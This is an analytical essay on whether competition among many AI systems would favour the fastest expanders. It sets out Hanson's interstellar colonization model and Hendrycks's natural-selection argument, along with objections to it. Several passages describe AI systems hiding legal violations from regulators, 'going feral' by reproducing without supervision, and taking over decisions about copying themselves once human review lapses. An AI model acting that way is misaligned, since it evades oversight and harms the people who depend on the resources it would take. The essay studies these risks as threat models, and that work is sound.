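# Would competition among many AI systems select for the fastest expansion?

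## The question and the terms it needs

If many independent AI systems one day compete for energy and matter, those that expand fastest may come to hold almost all of these resources, even if most of the others would have been content with a limited amount. The idea comes from economics and evolutionary biology. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked it out for colonists spreading between the stars in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He summarized it in *The Great Filter*, where he wrote that other colonists come to outnumber those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate. The argument applies to any actors that grow at different rates and pass on whatever makes them grow, which would include AI systems that ran their own mines and factories.

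Humans have a stake in this because they need the same resources as industry. They could lose those resources without anyone intending them harm, as voles do when builders pave a meadow. They could even lose land through ordinary sales. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that the price of a median US house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and that land might become much more valuable if people start filling the world with solar panels and robot factories. The pasture's owner might make a lot of money, but anyone who rents land or eats what grows on it would be bidding against the factories.

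Sunlight is the more extreme case. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors around the Sun that catches nearly all its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky (Yudkowsky credits the figure to a chatbot, but school geometry confirms it), so leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would lose the builders less than half a billionth of the light they could collect. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this loss is no reason to expect anyone to accept it, just as Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, will not send a stranger $77, about the same fraction of his wealth. That seems right, but it leaves open whether some builders would leave the hole anyway, and whether those who did would fall behind.

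### Selection without intention

Selection here means a change in who holds resources, intended or not, that happens because some actors grow faster and pass on the traits that make them grow faster. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) wrote that natural selection requires individuals to vary, variants to survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited. If some AI systems reinvest nine tenths of their output in growth, others reinvest half, and each copy reinvests at the same rate as its original, all three conditions are met. Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, with no particular mechanism of inheritance, so copying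 a file could meet the third condition just as copying a gene does.

Selection also doesn't need scarcity or struggle. Two strains of bacteria with different division times will change in proportion even in a flask with more broth than either can use. Lewontin also describes test-tube experiments in which strands of RNA evolved with an enzyme to copy them. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original grows by a factor of about 42,000 in an hour. RNA has no goals, so the experiments show clearly that selection can run without purpose. They also show that which strand is fastest depends on the surroundings, because without the chemical both strands doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

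Even when people act with purposes, competition can lead to a result that nobody aimed at. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the spread of farming as its main example. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. Assadi calls this kind of outcome an "evolutionary future", one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi called this history a plausible big-picture account and admitted that no memoirs survive in which a forager explains the decision to farm.

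We can't infer from selection alone which trait will win. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who also argued from natural selection but reached the opposite conclusion, that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive and that they would fill the galaxy. Showing that selection favors the fastest expansion requires further premises and some arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of shares

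Under compound growth, a persistent difference in growth rates eventually outweighs a head start. If one actor holds 1% of all resources and grows faster than everyone else combined by a constant gap g, the ratio of its resources to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of e^(gt) after t years. They draw level when e^(gt) = 99, or t = ln 99 / g, which is about 4.6 / g. A gap of one percentage point a year gives parity in about 460 years, and a gap of ten points in about 46.

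| Years elapsed | Small actor's share, gap of 1 point | Small actor's share, gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 46 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 92 | 2.5% | 99% |
| 460 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 920 | 99% | almost 100% |

The wait depends only on the logarithm of the starting share. An actor that starts with one millionth of everything, a share ten thousand times smaller than the one in the table, waits only three times as long.

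However, a small actor that grows faster can overtake the majority only if the difference in growth rates lasts long enough, and that requires resources to grow into. If the majority grows at 2% a year and the small actor at 3%, then by the time they draw level, each holds roughly ten thousand times what the majority started with. The resources within reach may not be enough for that. Far less is needed if the majority has stopped growing because it has enough, since the small actor then catches up when total resources have only doubled.

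If an actor stops expanding while others continue, its share of the total shrinks, and it tends to zero if the total grows without limit. Suppose the actor holds 10 units out of 100 and the rest grow at 3% a year. Its share falls to just over half a percent after a century and about 0.03% after two, though it still has its 10 units. The distinction matters for humans because a person needs a certain amount of sunlight, whatever percentage of the total that is. A shrinking share becomes dangerous when it leaves the holder unable to keep that amount because others can seize it, outbid the holder for it or intercept it on the way.

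The same calculation can be applied to Yudkowsky's figure. If an industry growing 10% a year gave up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its growth so that Earth could keep its sunlight, it would take about 22 billion years to fall behind an otherwise identical rival by a factor of 2.7. Competition for growth would therefore not force the owners of a finished Dyson shell to darken Earth; they would do so only out of indifference. Competition would be much more dangerous for humans early in an expansion, when the mines and factories are still on Earth and leaving it alone means giving up most of the usable resources.

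### Kinds of world and kinds of actor

In a multipolar world, many independent actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the alternative a singleton, which is a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent threats to itself and set the rules for everyone. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that its followers enforce on one another. Bostrom stresses that a singleton, like a liberal state, may contain many kinds of agents with their own goals. The number of AI systems therefore doesn't determine whether their world is multipolar. A million of them would form a singleton if they lived under one law that none could break. A government of all Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space could challenge it.

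Actors also differ in what they want resources for. A satiable goal, such as keeping one town supplied with clean water, can be met with a finite amount of resources, and having more adds nothing or almost nothing. A pure expander values growth for its own sake and keeps nothing back for other uses. A patient expander grows as fast as it can now so that it can later use the resources for something else, such as creating happy lives or making paperclips.

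In the literature, pure expanders are called "locusts". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the word throughout *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, but then regrets it because it makes the beings sound like pests, and offers "power maximizer" instead. His distinction between two kinds of race is more useful. When two patient expanders waste resources trying to outrun each other, both lose something they wanted, so both would gladly agree to slow down. A pure expander would not want that agreement, because it wants the race itself. When a listener objected that the first such beings would be only half locust, Carlsmith replied that the pressure would still push them towards pure expansion. His reply assumes that each further step towards pure expansion adds some speed, which is disputed.

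### The commons and the premises

An open-access commons is a resource that anyone may take from and nobody can fence off, such as a blackberry hedge beside a public footpath. Everyone would prefer ripe berries, but a berry left to ripen goes to somebody else, so people pick them early and eat them sour. A keen picker may drive out at dawn to beat the neighbours. The petrol produces no extra berries and only helps that picker get there first. This is an example of "burning" resources, which here means spending them only to get ahead of rivals, so that they are lost to every other use. Hanson's commons is the supply of unoccupied star systems, each of which goes to whoever lands first.

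The claim that competition selects for the fastest expansion then needs five premises.

1. Unclaimed resources remain. Once every resource has an owner able to keep it, an actor can grow only by trade, by conquest or by making better use of what it has.
2. Actors differ in how fast they expand. Bostrom allows that all advanced cultures might converge on the same values, which would leave nothing to select among.
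3. Copies and successors inherit the difference. If an eager expander's descendants are no more eager than anyone else's, its lead does not compound.
4. Faster growth costs something that other goals want. In Trammell's account of a fully automated economy the cost is consumption: absent shocks or heavy redistribution, nearly everything ends up with those who save most and invest for the highest long-run return. If speed cost nothing, actors of every kind could travel at the same top speed and selection would have no grip on their goals.
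5. Nobody can enforce a limit. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, makes the mix of "personalities" among humanity's descendants depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

Only the premises that growth rates differ and that these differences are inherited come from Lewontin. With the other premises, a shift in proportions also means that someone loses. Hanson presented the 1998 assumptions as common in the field, not as the only reasonable ones.

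Writers have taken four positions on these premises. Hanson thinks that where the premises hold, selection for speed will eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. A second group holds that patient expanders can match pure expanders almost exactly and still have most of the resources left to enjoy. A third expects AI systems with satiable goals to stop competing once they have enough, which would end the race. Bostrom and Carlsmith emphasize coordination, through a singleton or agreements among rivals, though Carlsmith thinks agreement alone cannot deal with pure expanders.

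How bad it would be to lose such a race is a separate dispute. Assadi defines an evolutionary future without calling it good or bad. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, traces human values themselves to Malthusian competition.

Assadi also proposes a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. Three things could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defence advantage, meaning that resources are much easier to hold than to take. The bound is the product of the chances that each will be missing, given that the ones before it are missing too. If each of those chances is one half, the probability is at least one in eight. The bound holds only for someone who believes that an evolutionary future must follow whenever all three are missing. People who think patience or satiable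 goals would prevent such a future reject that assumption, since they describe worlds with nobody in charge in which the fastest expanders still fail to take over.

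## The original argument: a race between the stars

Hanson wrote his 1998 paper about a puzzle in astronomy. The universe is old and full of stars, yet nobody has seen signs of anyone using them. Astronomers who discussed this mostly guessed what advanced civilizations would want, from filling every niche to giving up growth. Hanson wanted a prediction that didn't depend on such guesses, and he could base one on selection for speed. He credits the idea to a comment by Carl Feynman.

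Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise the paper. Nine years later he was still citing it as a working paper. By then he had retold the argument without equations. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* uses it to forecast how some of humanity's descendants might live in a million years.

### The assumptions

Hanson's "seeds" are self-reproducing probes that might be as small as a grain of pollen or as big as a battleship. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star system, builds mines and factories there, and uses them to launch more seeds toward oases farther out. Hanson makes five main assumptions about this cycle.

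1. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to the first seed that lands.
2. Neither matter nor information travels faster than light.
3. Technology has more or less stopped improving, and everyone has nearly the same technology.
4. Colonists differ in their strategies, and their descendants tend to keep the strategy they inherit.
5. The cycle repeats over many generations.

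People on the mailing list where Hanson discussed the paper questioned the first assumption, since a civilization able to cross between stars could presumably foresee a wasteful race and forbid it. Hal Finney suggested that the founders could lock certain principles into their daughter colonies, and Samantha Atkins asked why anyone would expect such advanced beings to have no compassion. In a reply headed *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, Hanson (2000) answered that the difficulty is coordinating and committing. Firms that sell the same product would all gain by keeping prices high, but each would gain more by secretly undercutting the others, so prices usually fall even though the firms are clever and rich.

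A single colonizing agency could assign property rights and expand slowly. But if some "sooners" (named after settlers who entered Oklahoma before the land was legally open) get ahead of it, the agency's police will reach each oasis only after the sooners have left for the next one. Hanson thought a technology that projects force farther and faster than colonists can reproduce would change this, but he found one hard to imagine.

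Because of the speed limit and the end of technical progress, a government at the centre can't send anything faster than the frontier colonists can, or invent a way to catch up. Its threats and rewards therefore become less effective as the frontier recedes, though Hanson allows for an earlier period in which coordination could still work.

Hanson adds several physical assumptions. No seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one trip, and more seeds fail the farther they fly, so the quickest way to travel a long distance is to stop often and rebuild. Each oasis has a limited amount of material that colonists can use quickly, and neighbouring oases gain little by pooling theirs. Holding an oasis requires far fewer resources than seizing one. Under these assumptions, colonists get ahead by reaching empty oases first. If conquest were worthwhile, selection might favour large armies over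 fast seeds, and if pooling were worthwhile, rich and crowded regions might outcompete the pioneers. Hanson grants that on Earth, people well behind a frontier have recently competed effectively with those on it because of economies of scale, which he assumes oases lack.

### From one landing to the next

The central quantity in the model is G, or generational growth. It is the number of seeds that one landed seed can expect to deliver to the next region out:

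G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Distance a seed flies from one oasis to the next |
| T | Time from one landing to the next |
| v | Speed of a seed in flight |
| s = T − x/v | Time spent at the oasis before launching |
| R(s) | Resources a colony can spend on seeds after time s, once it has paid for its launch site |
| C | Cost of each additional seed |
| A | Number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight |

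A full cycle takes time T. The flight takes x/v of that, and the colony grows for the rest. It can then build N = R/C seeds, and one in A of these arrives. A longer flight covers more distance, but fewer seeds survive it. Growing for longer lets the colony build more seeds but delays them all. A line of colonists moves outward by x every T, so its average speed is x/T.

G counts the seeds that survive the flight, but some of those will reach oases that are already occupied. Hanson therefore multiplies G by Q, the chance that a seed lands at an unoccupied oasis. At the leading edge, nearly every oasis ahead is still empty, so Q is close to 1 and can be ignored.

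Suppose each landed seed at the apparent leading edge leads to two more landed seeds (G = 2). A colony there could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and land an average of 1.5 seeds instead of two. Its descendants would still multiply, and they would move outward faster than everyone else. After enough generations they would fill the oases beyond the supposed edge, so it wasn't really the edge. The same reasoning applies whenever G is above 1, however slightly. If G is below 1, the line dies out.

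The leading edge therefore moves at the greatest x/T for which G is at least 1. G equals exactly 1 at that speed, because if it were higher, some colonists could give up the surplus to travel faster. Since G is N divided by A, each oasis launches just as many seeds as are needed for one survivor. On average, then, one seed from each oasis colonizes another, whether the oasis launches ten or ten trillion. Similarly, a plant may scatter thousands of seeds, of which one on average grows up to scatter its own.

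The one-survivor result holds for a flat front, which is a good approximation far from the origin. Where the front is noticeably round, each generation has a larger volume to fill than the last, and Hanson expects colonists to move a bit more slowly so that more seeds survive.

Almost by definition, the fastest colonists end up in front. The derivation also shows that a colony that uses part of its resources for art, or for a comfortable life for its members, falls behind, because it has fewer seeds to launch and must then wait longer or make shorter flights. How far it falls behind depends on how much faster those resources would have made it.

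### An illustration with numbers

The functions in this example keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real technology. Let a colony's resources grow as the cube of its time at the oasis, so R = s³. Let losses in flight be A = e^x, so about 37% of seeds survive each unit of distance. Each seed takes one unit of resources to make and travels at speed 1.

The condition G = 1 becomes s³ = e^x, or x = 3 ln s. A full cycle takes s + x, so the line moves at speed x/(s + x), which is greatest when x/s is greatest. This happens at s = e, or about 2.72, where x = 3. The table compares this with other lengths of stay, with the seeds in each case flying as far as they can while still leaving one survivor.

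| Time at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance flown | Speed of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.22 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.510 |
| 2.72 | 20 | 3 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 64 | 4.16 | 0.510 |
| 8 | 512 | 6.24 | 0.438 |

With the best strategy, a colony launches about 20 seeds and one survives. The wave moves at about half the speed of the seeds, because colonists spend nearly as long growing at each stop as they do flying. With this strategy, a 1% longer stay yields 3% more resources and a 1% longer flight needs 3% more seeds, so neither change would make the wave faster.

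If one line of colonists keeps back half its resources for some other purpose, each seed in effect takes twice the resources, so C = 2. The best distance is still 3, but the colony has to stay 3.42 units of time instead of 2.72, and the wave slows from 0.525 to 0.467, or by 11%. The slowdown is small because a colony's resources grow so quickly that it can double them by staying 26% longer, and the flight takes no longer than before. Keeping back 1% slows the wave by only 0.16%.

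Even so, the gap grows with each flight. The line that keeps back half falls a whole flight behind its rivals after they have made about nine, and the line that keeps back 1% does so after about 630. If each flight were 30 light-years, 630 flights would cover around 19,000 light-years, less than a fifth of the width of the Milky Way. On these numbers, a line that kept back even a little for luxuries would eventually lose its place at the front, as long as it was otherwise identical to its rivals and there was enough empty space left to cross.

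These percentages depend heavily on how colonies grow. If resources grew in direct proportion to time, so that R = s, keeping back half of them would slow the wave by 42%. Nobody knows the real growth function. Hanson derives his results from general properties of the curves, such as whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, and doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume.

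### Tough seeds, patient colonists and late departures

Seeds can differ in what Hanson calls hardness, their ability to withstand dust, cosmic rays and their own breakdowns. If the death rate per unit of distance is constant, a seed that is twice as hard faces half that rate, and A falls to its square root. On a flight that only one plain seed in a trillion would survive, one in a million seeds twice as hard would survive, as would one in a thousand seeds four times as hard. In the illustration above, a colony could therefore spend about 4.5 times the resources on each seed to double its hardness and still land one.

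This gives some idea of how much effort competition could draw into a single trait. Colonists at the edge would devote enormous resources to better shielding, since rivals who did so would otherwise leave them behind. It also means that much of the growth at each oasis goes into seeds that never arrive. In his summary of the paper, Hanson describes "great growth at oases" matched by "great death between them".

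Colonists in the model are both very patient and very hurried. Far from the origin, the wave keeps a constant shape as it moves, and the value of landing a seed depends only on how far behind the edge it lands. A colonist would therefore be equally happy to land a seed now or a million years from now, provided that the later landing was just as close to the edge, which by then would be much farther out. Hanson calls this infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. He suggests it may matter for how colonists would treat research, though his model does not include technical progress.

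Hanson's colonists at the edge have no such patience for returns that stay in one place. A landing at a fixed oasis loses value with each delay, because the edge keeps moving away. In the illustration, the loss at the edge is 110% per unit of time, the same rate at which the colony's resources are growing when it launches. Collectors built around a star might yield large returns over ten million years and still be worth nothing to these colonists. Unlike patient expanders, they plan no later use for the resources and want only a place further along.

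Even these hurried colonists don't leave an oasis as soon as they can. Suppose a colony doubles every year and half its seeds die in each light-year of flight. Each extra year at the oasis then produces enough seeds to offset the deaths from one more light-year of flight. The colony has to build its launch site only once however long it stays, so a longer stay followed by a longer flight gives a slightly higher average speed. Colonists therefore gain by waiting until doubling takes more than a year. Hanson proves that colonists launch only once local growth has begun to slow, both at a leading edge with a constant death rate and everywhere in a steadily moving wave.

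He applies this to the solar system. Economic growth rates have tended to rise over human history, and colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave in earnest until that trend reversed. This suggests that colonists competing to reach other stars would first use up the quick growth available at home.

### Falling behind

Random delays and accidents gradually cause most colonists to fall behind the edge, even those who follow the fastest strategy. Eventually most of the colonized universe lies far behind the edge, so what colonists do there affects the total more than anything that happens at the edge.

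Hanson first works out what happens if those who fall behind still want only to catch up. More and more of the oases within reach have owners, so a seed may survive its flight but find no free oasis. Each generation stays longer at its oasis than the last. If the hardness of seeds is fixed, each generation also launches more seeds, at lower speeds. Later generations accept poorer kinds of oasis and devote more resources to finding out which are still free. On average, they grow in number and fall farther behind.

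Colonists who fall behind the frontier keep trying to catch up, because luck put them behind and might carry them forward again. Lineages that give up easily leave few descendants near the frontier. Hanson even expects those behind to seek risk. They would give up a seed of middling speed for a gamble between a very fast one and a very slow one, and they would search the map for unlikely shortcuts.

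Such colonists stop expanding before they fill every oasis. To keep its numbers up, a line must land an average of at least one seed per colony at an empty oasis. If the richest oasis can produce a thousand seeds, each seed needs a better than one in a thousand chance of landing at an empty oasis, even if every seed survives the flight. For the same reason, colonists have a minimum growth rate they will accept, and they pass over any material that would give slower growth.

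A great deal of matter might fall into this category. Hanson explained in the 1999 post that the race uses up whatever helps a seed grow quickly into a launch site. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, a passing wave might leave plenty of asteroids and few comets. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and goes out, leaving the thick trunks mostly unharmed. Starlight and the mass of stars may also be left behind, since collecting them takes so long. The title of the 1998 paper is therefore a little misleading, because racers would leave the part of the commons that takes too long to use.

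On the mailing list, Finney imagined a second, slower wave of colonists adapted to what the first left behind, and Hanson agreed that there might be a third and a fourth as well. His 1998 paper considers a second wave that starts from the same place as the first. If it moves at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it will have reached less than half the volume that the first has, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. But all the space behind the first wave is eventually open to it, unless somebody has settled there in the meantime. Hanson lists later waves among the things he has not properly modelled.

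Astronomy offers little help in checking this. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light, and he shows that his model is compatible with such a quiet neighbourhood even if a wave has passed through. He also says that the sky isn't puzzling if colonization waves hardly ever start. That seems to me the simpler explanation, so the lack of visible activity is not evidence that the race happens. Better evidence would be a wall of frontier activity at some distance, wrecked seeds and abandoned mines nearby, or a shortage of specifically the materials that allow the fastest growth.

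### Staying put

The interior is left empty and burnt-over only if nobody stays there. In the 1998 paper, few stay behind, and if launching seeds slows the local economy, those who do try to leave as soon as they can. Yet within weeks of announcing the paper, Hanson heard on the mailing list that mutations would produce "squatters", who would settle where the pioneers had passed. In April 1998 he replied that this was plausible and that he hadn't modelled it.

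When he returned to the question in the 2008 chapter, he gave these settlers a large role. A line of colonists can keep up with the edge for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources at oases that have already fallen far behind, because those resources had little chance of helping anyone get back to the front. The people who stay can develop what the racers left and then send seeds to the deserted oases around them. If a few colonists stayed at every oasis, or even at only a few, most of the region would soon be well developed.

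Competition for the edge selects against leaving people behind, but Hanson thinks the selection is weak. In the illustration, keeping back the resources for one seed in twenty at every stop, including those at the very edge, would slow a colony's wave by only 0.8%. If a colony launched a trillion seeds, keeping back the resources for one would make almost no difference.

The first settlers can then hold what they have, because conquest uses more resources than it yields. An attacker might need few resources to wreck an oasis with long-range weapons, but wouldn't gain the oasis's resources by doing so. According to Hanson, who owns the interior long afterwards therefore depends on how large a share of the leading edge each type of colonist had when the wave went by, and how often those colonists left settlers behind. Suppose two types pass through in equal numbers, and one leaves settlers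 at one oasis in a hundred while the other leaves them at one in ten thousand. The first type ends up with about 99% of the settled oases. A type that never leaves settlers behind ends up with none, even if it led the whole way.

This qualifies the claim that the fastest expanders come to hold almost everything. In Hanson's later version, the race determines who gets near a new oasis in time to claim it, but habits that the race barely affects determine who keeps it. He describes these habits as somewhat arbitrary, since they depend on unforeseeable details of how colonists pass on their behaviour. A lineage still has to stay close to the front to have a chance at an oasis.

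The first half of this has a human parallel. Scientific American's *Why Pioneers Breed Like Rabbits* covers a study which found that families who colonized the Canadian frontier contributed more to the modern population's genes than those who stayed home. But the study doesn't show that the descendants kept their ancestors' urge to move on.

Cooperation could also ease the race behind the frontier. In March 1998 Wei Dai suggested on the mailing list that the pressure for speed might act only at the borders between regions, with each region concentrating its resources there and leaving its interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. Ten years later he allowed for "threads" of cooperating colonists, each occupying a long strip of space behind its own patch of the frontier. Members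 of a thread would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. They would lose less to congestion, but they would still race neighbouring threads, and the threads that performed better would slowly widen their part of the frontier.

### What Hanson claims for it

Hanson is only modestly confident in the scenario. He sees at least a 5% chance that his package of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Taken literally, this implies an expected share of at least 0.25%. He thinks that would be a good result for a forecast so far ahead, and that the analysis is a useful baseline even if its assumptions fail badly.

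Hanson declines to call the outcome good or bad. Life at the edge would be hard, with almost nothing left for luxuries, as it is for most wild animals and was for most people in history. He says that those living it could still find value and happiness, and would regard their hardship as normal. He can imagine better and worse worlds, and says that whether this one repels or attracts him must depend on which alternatives are realistic.

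## The argument applied to many AI systems on Earth and in the solar system

Hanson's colonists leave home only once growth there has slowed, so an earlier stage of the same competition could take place on Earth. An AI system spreads when somebody buys more chips and the electricity and land to run them. An owner who wants a second copy pays only for the hardware, because the system doesn't have to be trained again.

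### From one firm's choice to an economy nobody chose

A hypothetical freight company uses an AI system to plan its routes, and a human dispatcher checks every plan. The dispatcher changes almost nothing for a year, so the company drops the check and cuts its prices. Rivals have to do the same or lose customers. Later the company lets the system buy fuel and hire drivers, and eventually decide where to build depots. Each step makes sense to the person who takes it, so the freight business passes to machines without any manager having chosen that outcome.

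Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies to start by giving AI systems detailed instructions and checking their work carefully, then to give them vague goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In his account, companies and countries that resist this change lose out to those that accept it.

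So far the competition has changed only who makes the decisions. Competition favours expansion if the gains are reinvested in growth. Suppose AI-run firms earn 20% a year on their capital. Most reinvest half of their earnings and grow by 10% a year, while their owners spend the rest. A few firms, which start with 5% of all capital, reinvest nine tenths and grow by 18% a year. They hold half of all capital after about 42 years. If all the firms earned 100% a year instead, the same reinvestment rates would let these few reach half in about 12 years, because higher returns widen the gap between the growth rates. In both cases, total capital grows at least a hundredfold by then.

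The thrifty firms can gain share without attacking anyone, by buying more of the power stations, chips and fields that come up for sale. Other firms may respond by reinvesting more too, in which case nobody gains much share but the whole economy expands faster.

### What competition might strip away

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked how such competition would affect the minds taking part in it. He imagined digital minds that outsource their mental functions, one after another, to specialized modules that do the work more cheaply. The result might be a complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In his other scenario, humour, art and play no longer help anyone compete, so minds that only work outcompete minds that spend resources on such things. The first scenario depends on consciousness having no economic use, which nobody knows to be true, whereas the second requires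 only that enjoyment use resources.

Assadi distinguishes two ways competition could determine the future. It could produce a set of practices that stay dominant because technology has stopped changing. Or it could change what the competitors value, so that they would act on the new values even if they later became free to choose. For example, digital minds might become more focused, or more afraid of doing poor work, and lose traits that no longer helped them, as whales lost their feet.

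Modern life seems to contradict this, since many inefficient practices survive. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why such practices can survive now, both of which may be temporary. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, but that surplus could disappear if growth in wealth reaches a limit and population keeps rising. Technology also changes so quickly that the most efficient practice rarely has time to spread everywhere before conditions change again. The second reason suggests that selection might be weak in an AI economy while AI systems keep inventing things, and would become stronger once invention slowed. Hanson's model assumes that invention has already slowed.

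Hendrycks expects selection to act much sooner. He thinks AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions, because users adapt them to different tasks, new versions reuse the designs and training data of old ones, and people run more copies of the versions that work well. He argues that selection favours "selfish" systems, meaning systems that spread their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. This definition would include some systems that customers want. An AI that takes somebody's job often counts as selfish, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs.

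Hendrycks gives a more worrying example, in which a careful company tells its AI not to break the law and a careless one tells its AI not to get caught. He expects the second system to do better in general because it has more options, but whether it does depends on the penalties. Suppose a violation earns $10,000 and the authorities catch one in ten. With a fine of $50,000, a violation brings an average profit of $5,000. With a fine of $200,000, it brings an average loss of $10,000, and a system that could calculate this would obey the law. The danger is that AI systems may become better at hiding violations than regulators are at finding them.

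Hendrycks also cites the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed much better, but their makers understood them less. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weak evidence that AI systems will come to seek resources.

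He also argues that a system closely integrated into a company's daily work will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off. Banks keep decades-old software for much the same reason. But that software doesn't buy land or build power stations, so being hard to remove is not enough to make a system expand.

### Breeders and feral machines

The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the comparison with evolved animals. He argues, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Selfish Machine*, that AI systems didn't go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. His point about their past is fair, but Hendrycks is worried about future selection.

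In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in more detail. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider those conditions too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Drawing on Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest Darwinian cases, small variations arise without foresight and pass from parents to offspring. AI engineers, by contrast, can partly predict what a change will do. They also redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, which makes lines of descent less clear.

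Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones, so competition among breeders doesn't have to produce aggressive animals. The same goes for competition among AI companies and the AIs they build. Boudry and Friederich also draw analogies with nuclear energy and with aviation, where airlines compete fiercely on price, yet flying has become very safe.

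Hendrycks's paper already contained a partial answer. He argues that selection can work without parents or exact copying, and that rapid change just means many generations in a short time. This defends his use of the term "natural selection" but doesn't address the engineers' foresight. His better reply, elsewhere in the paper, is that some developers will build unselfish systems while others build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. Breeders also select only for what they can see, and a system that only appears useful may sell as well as a useful one.

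If every company copies the fastest-growing company's methods, selection between companies weakens because they no longer differ, but they all grow at the fastest rate. Rapid expansion could therefore become universal, as farming did, even if no lineage of AI systems outcompeted the others.

Docility might not prevent displacement either. Boudry and Friederich mention, while making another point, that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cows are docile and farmers control their breeding, but cattle have still displaced wild animals from a great deal of land because farmers wanted more cattle. Perfectly obedient AI systems could crowd people out in the same way if their owners kept wanting more of them.

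Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry describes a new paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without human control. They warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry believes the world is further from that situation than they suggest.

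All these writers treat control over copying as crucial. People could lose that control even if no AI escapes. If the freight company lets its AI decide how many copies of itself to run, and stops reviewing those decisions, it has given up the main thing a breeder controls.

Copying may also be much faster than selection. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing themselves thousands of times an hour. But selection can't favour the systems that are best at running a factory or planning a depot until the results come in, and concrete alone takes weeks to cure. Selection could be very quick for traits that show up in software, such as skill at getting onto other computers, and much slower for success in mining or construction.

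### Competition that rewards cooperation

Millidge gives a more hopeful account of a world with many competing AIs, which he calls "AI polytheism". He points out that plankton compete intensely in an ocean with few separate habitats, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Organisms have limited energy, so none can be best at everything. When one species does well, others evolve to exploit or resist it, so its advantage shrinks as it becomes common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Similarly, if most trading firms used the same AI, a rival that learned to predict it could profit from all of them.

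This is a good reason to expect variety, but variety is compatible with a race to expand. Each species of plankton still uses its energy for surviving and reproducing. The ocean is also more or less full already, whereas Hanson's argument is about resources that nobody has claimed. When a patch of sea suddenly fills with nutrients, fast-growing species bloom first.

Millidge also argues that competition rewards cooperation, since a group that works together can beat a larger number of isolated individuals. He thinks friendship and affection evolved because they help people cooperate, and anger because it leads them to punish cheats. AI societies might develop something similar if their members had roughly equal power, remembered past dealings, and could gain from trade. It would also help if they couldn't calculate the best moment for every betrayal, because they would have to rely on general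 rules such as not stealing.

AIs might meet some of these conditions better than humans do. They could exchange their internal states directly, which Millidge compares to telepathy, and inspect one another for signs of deception. They seem less likely to meet other conditions, because some AIs might be far more powerful than the rest, or clever enough to work out exactly when to cheat. An AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers would also have fewer possible trades than two humans with many interests.

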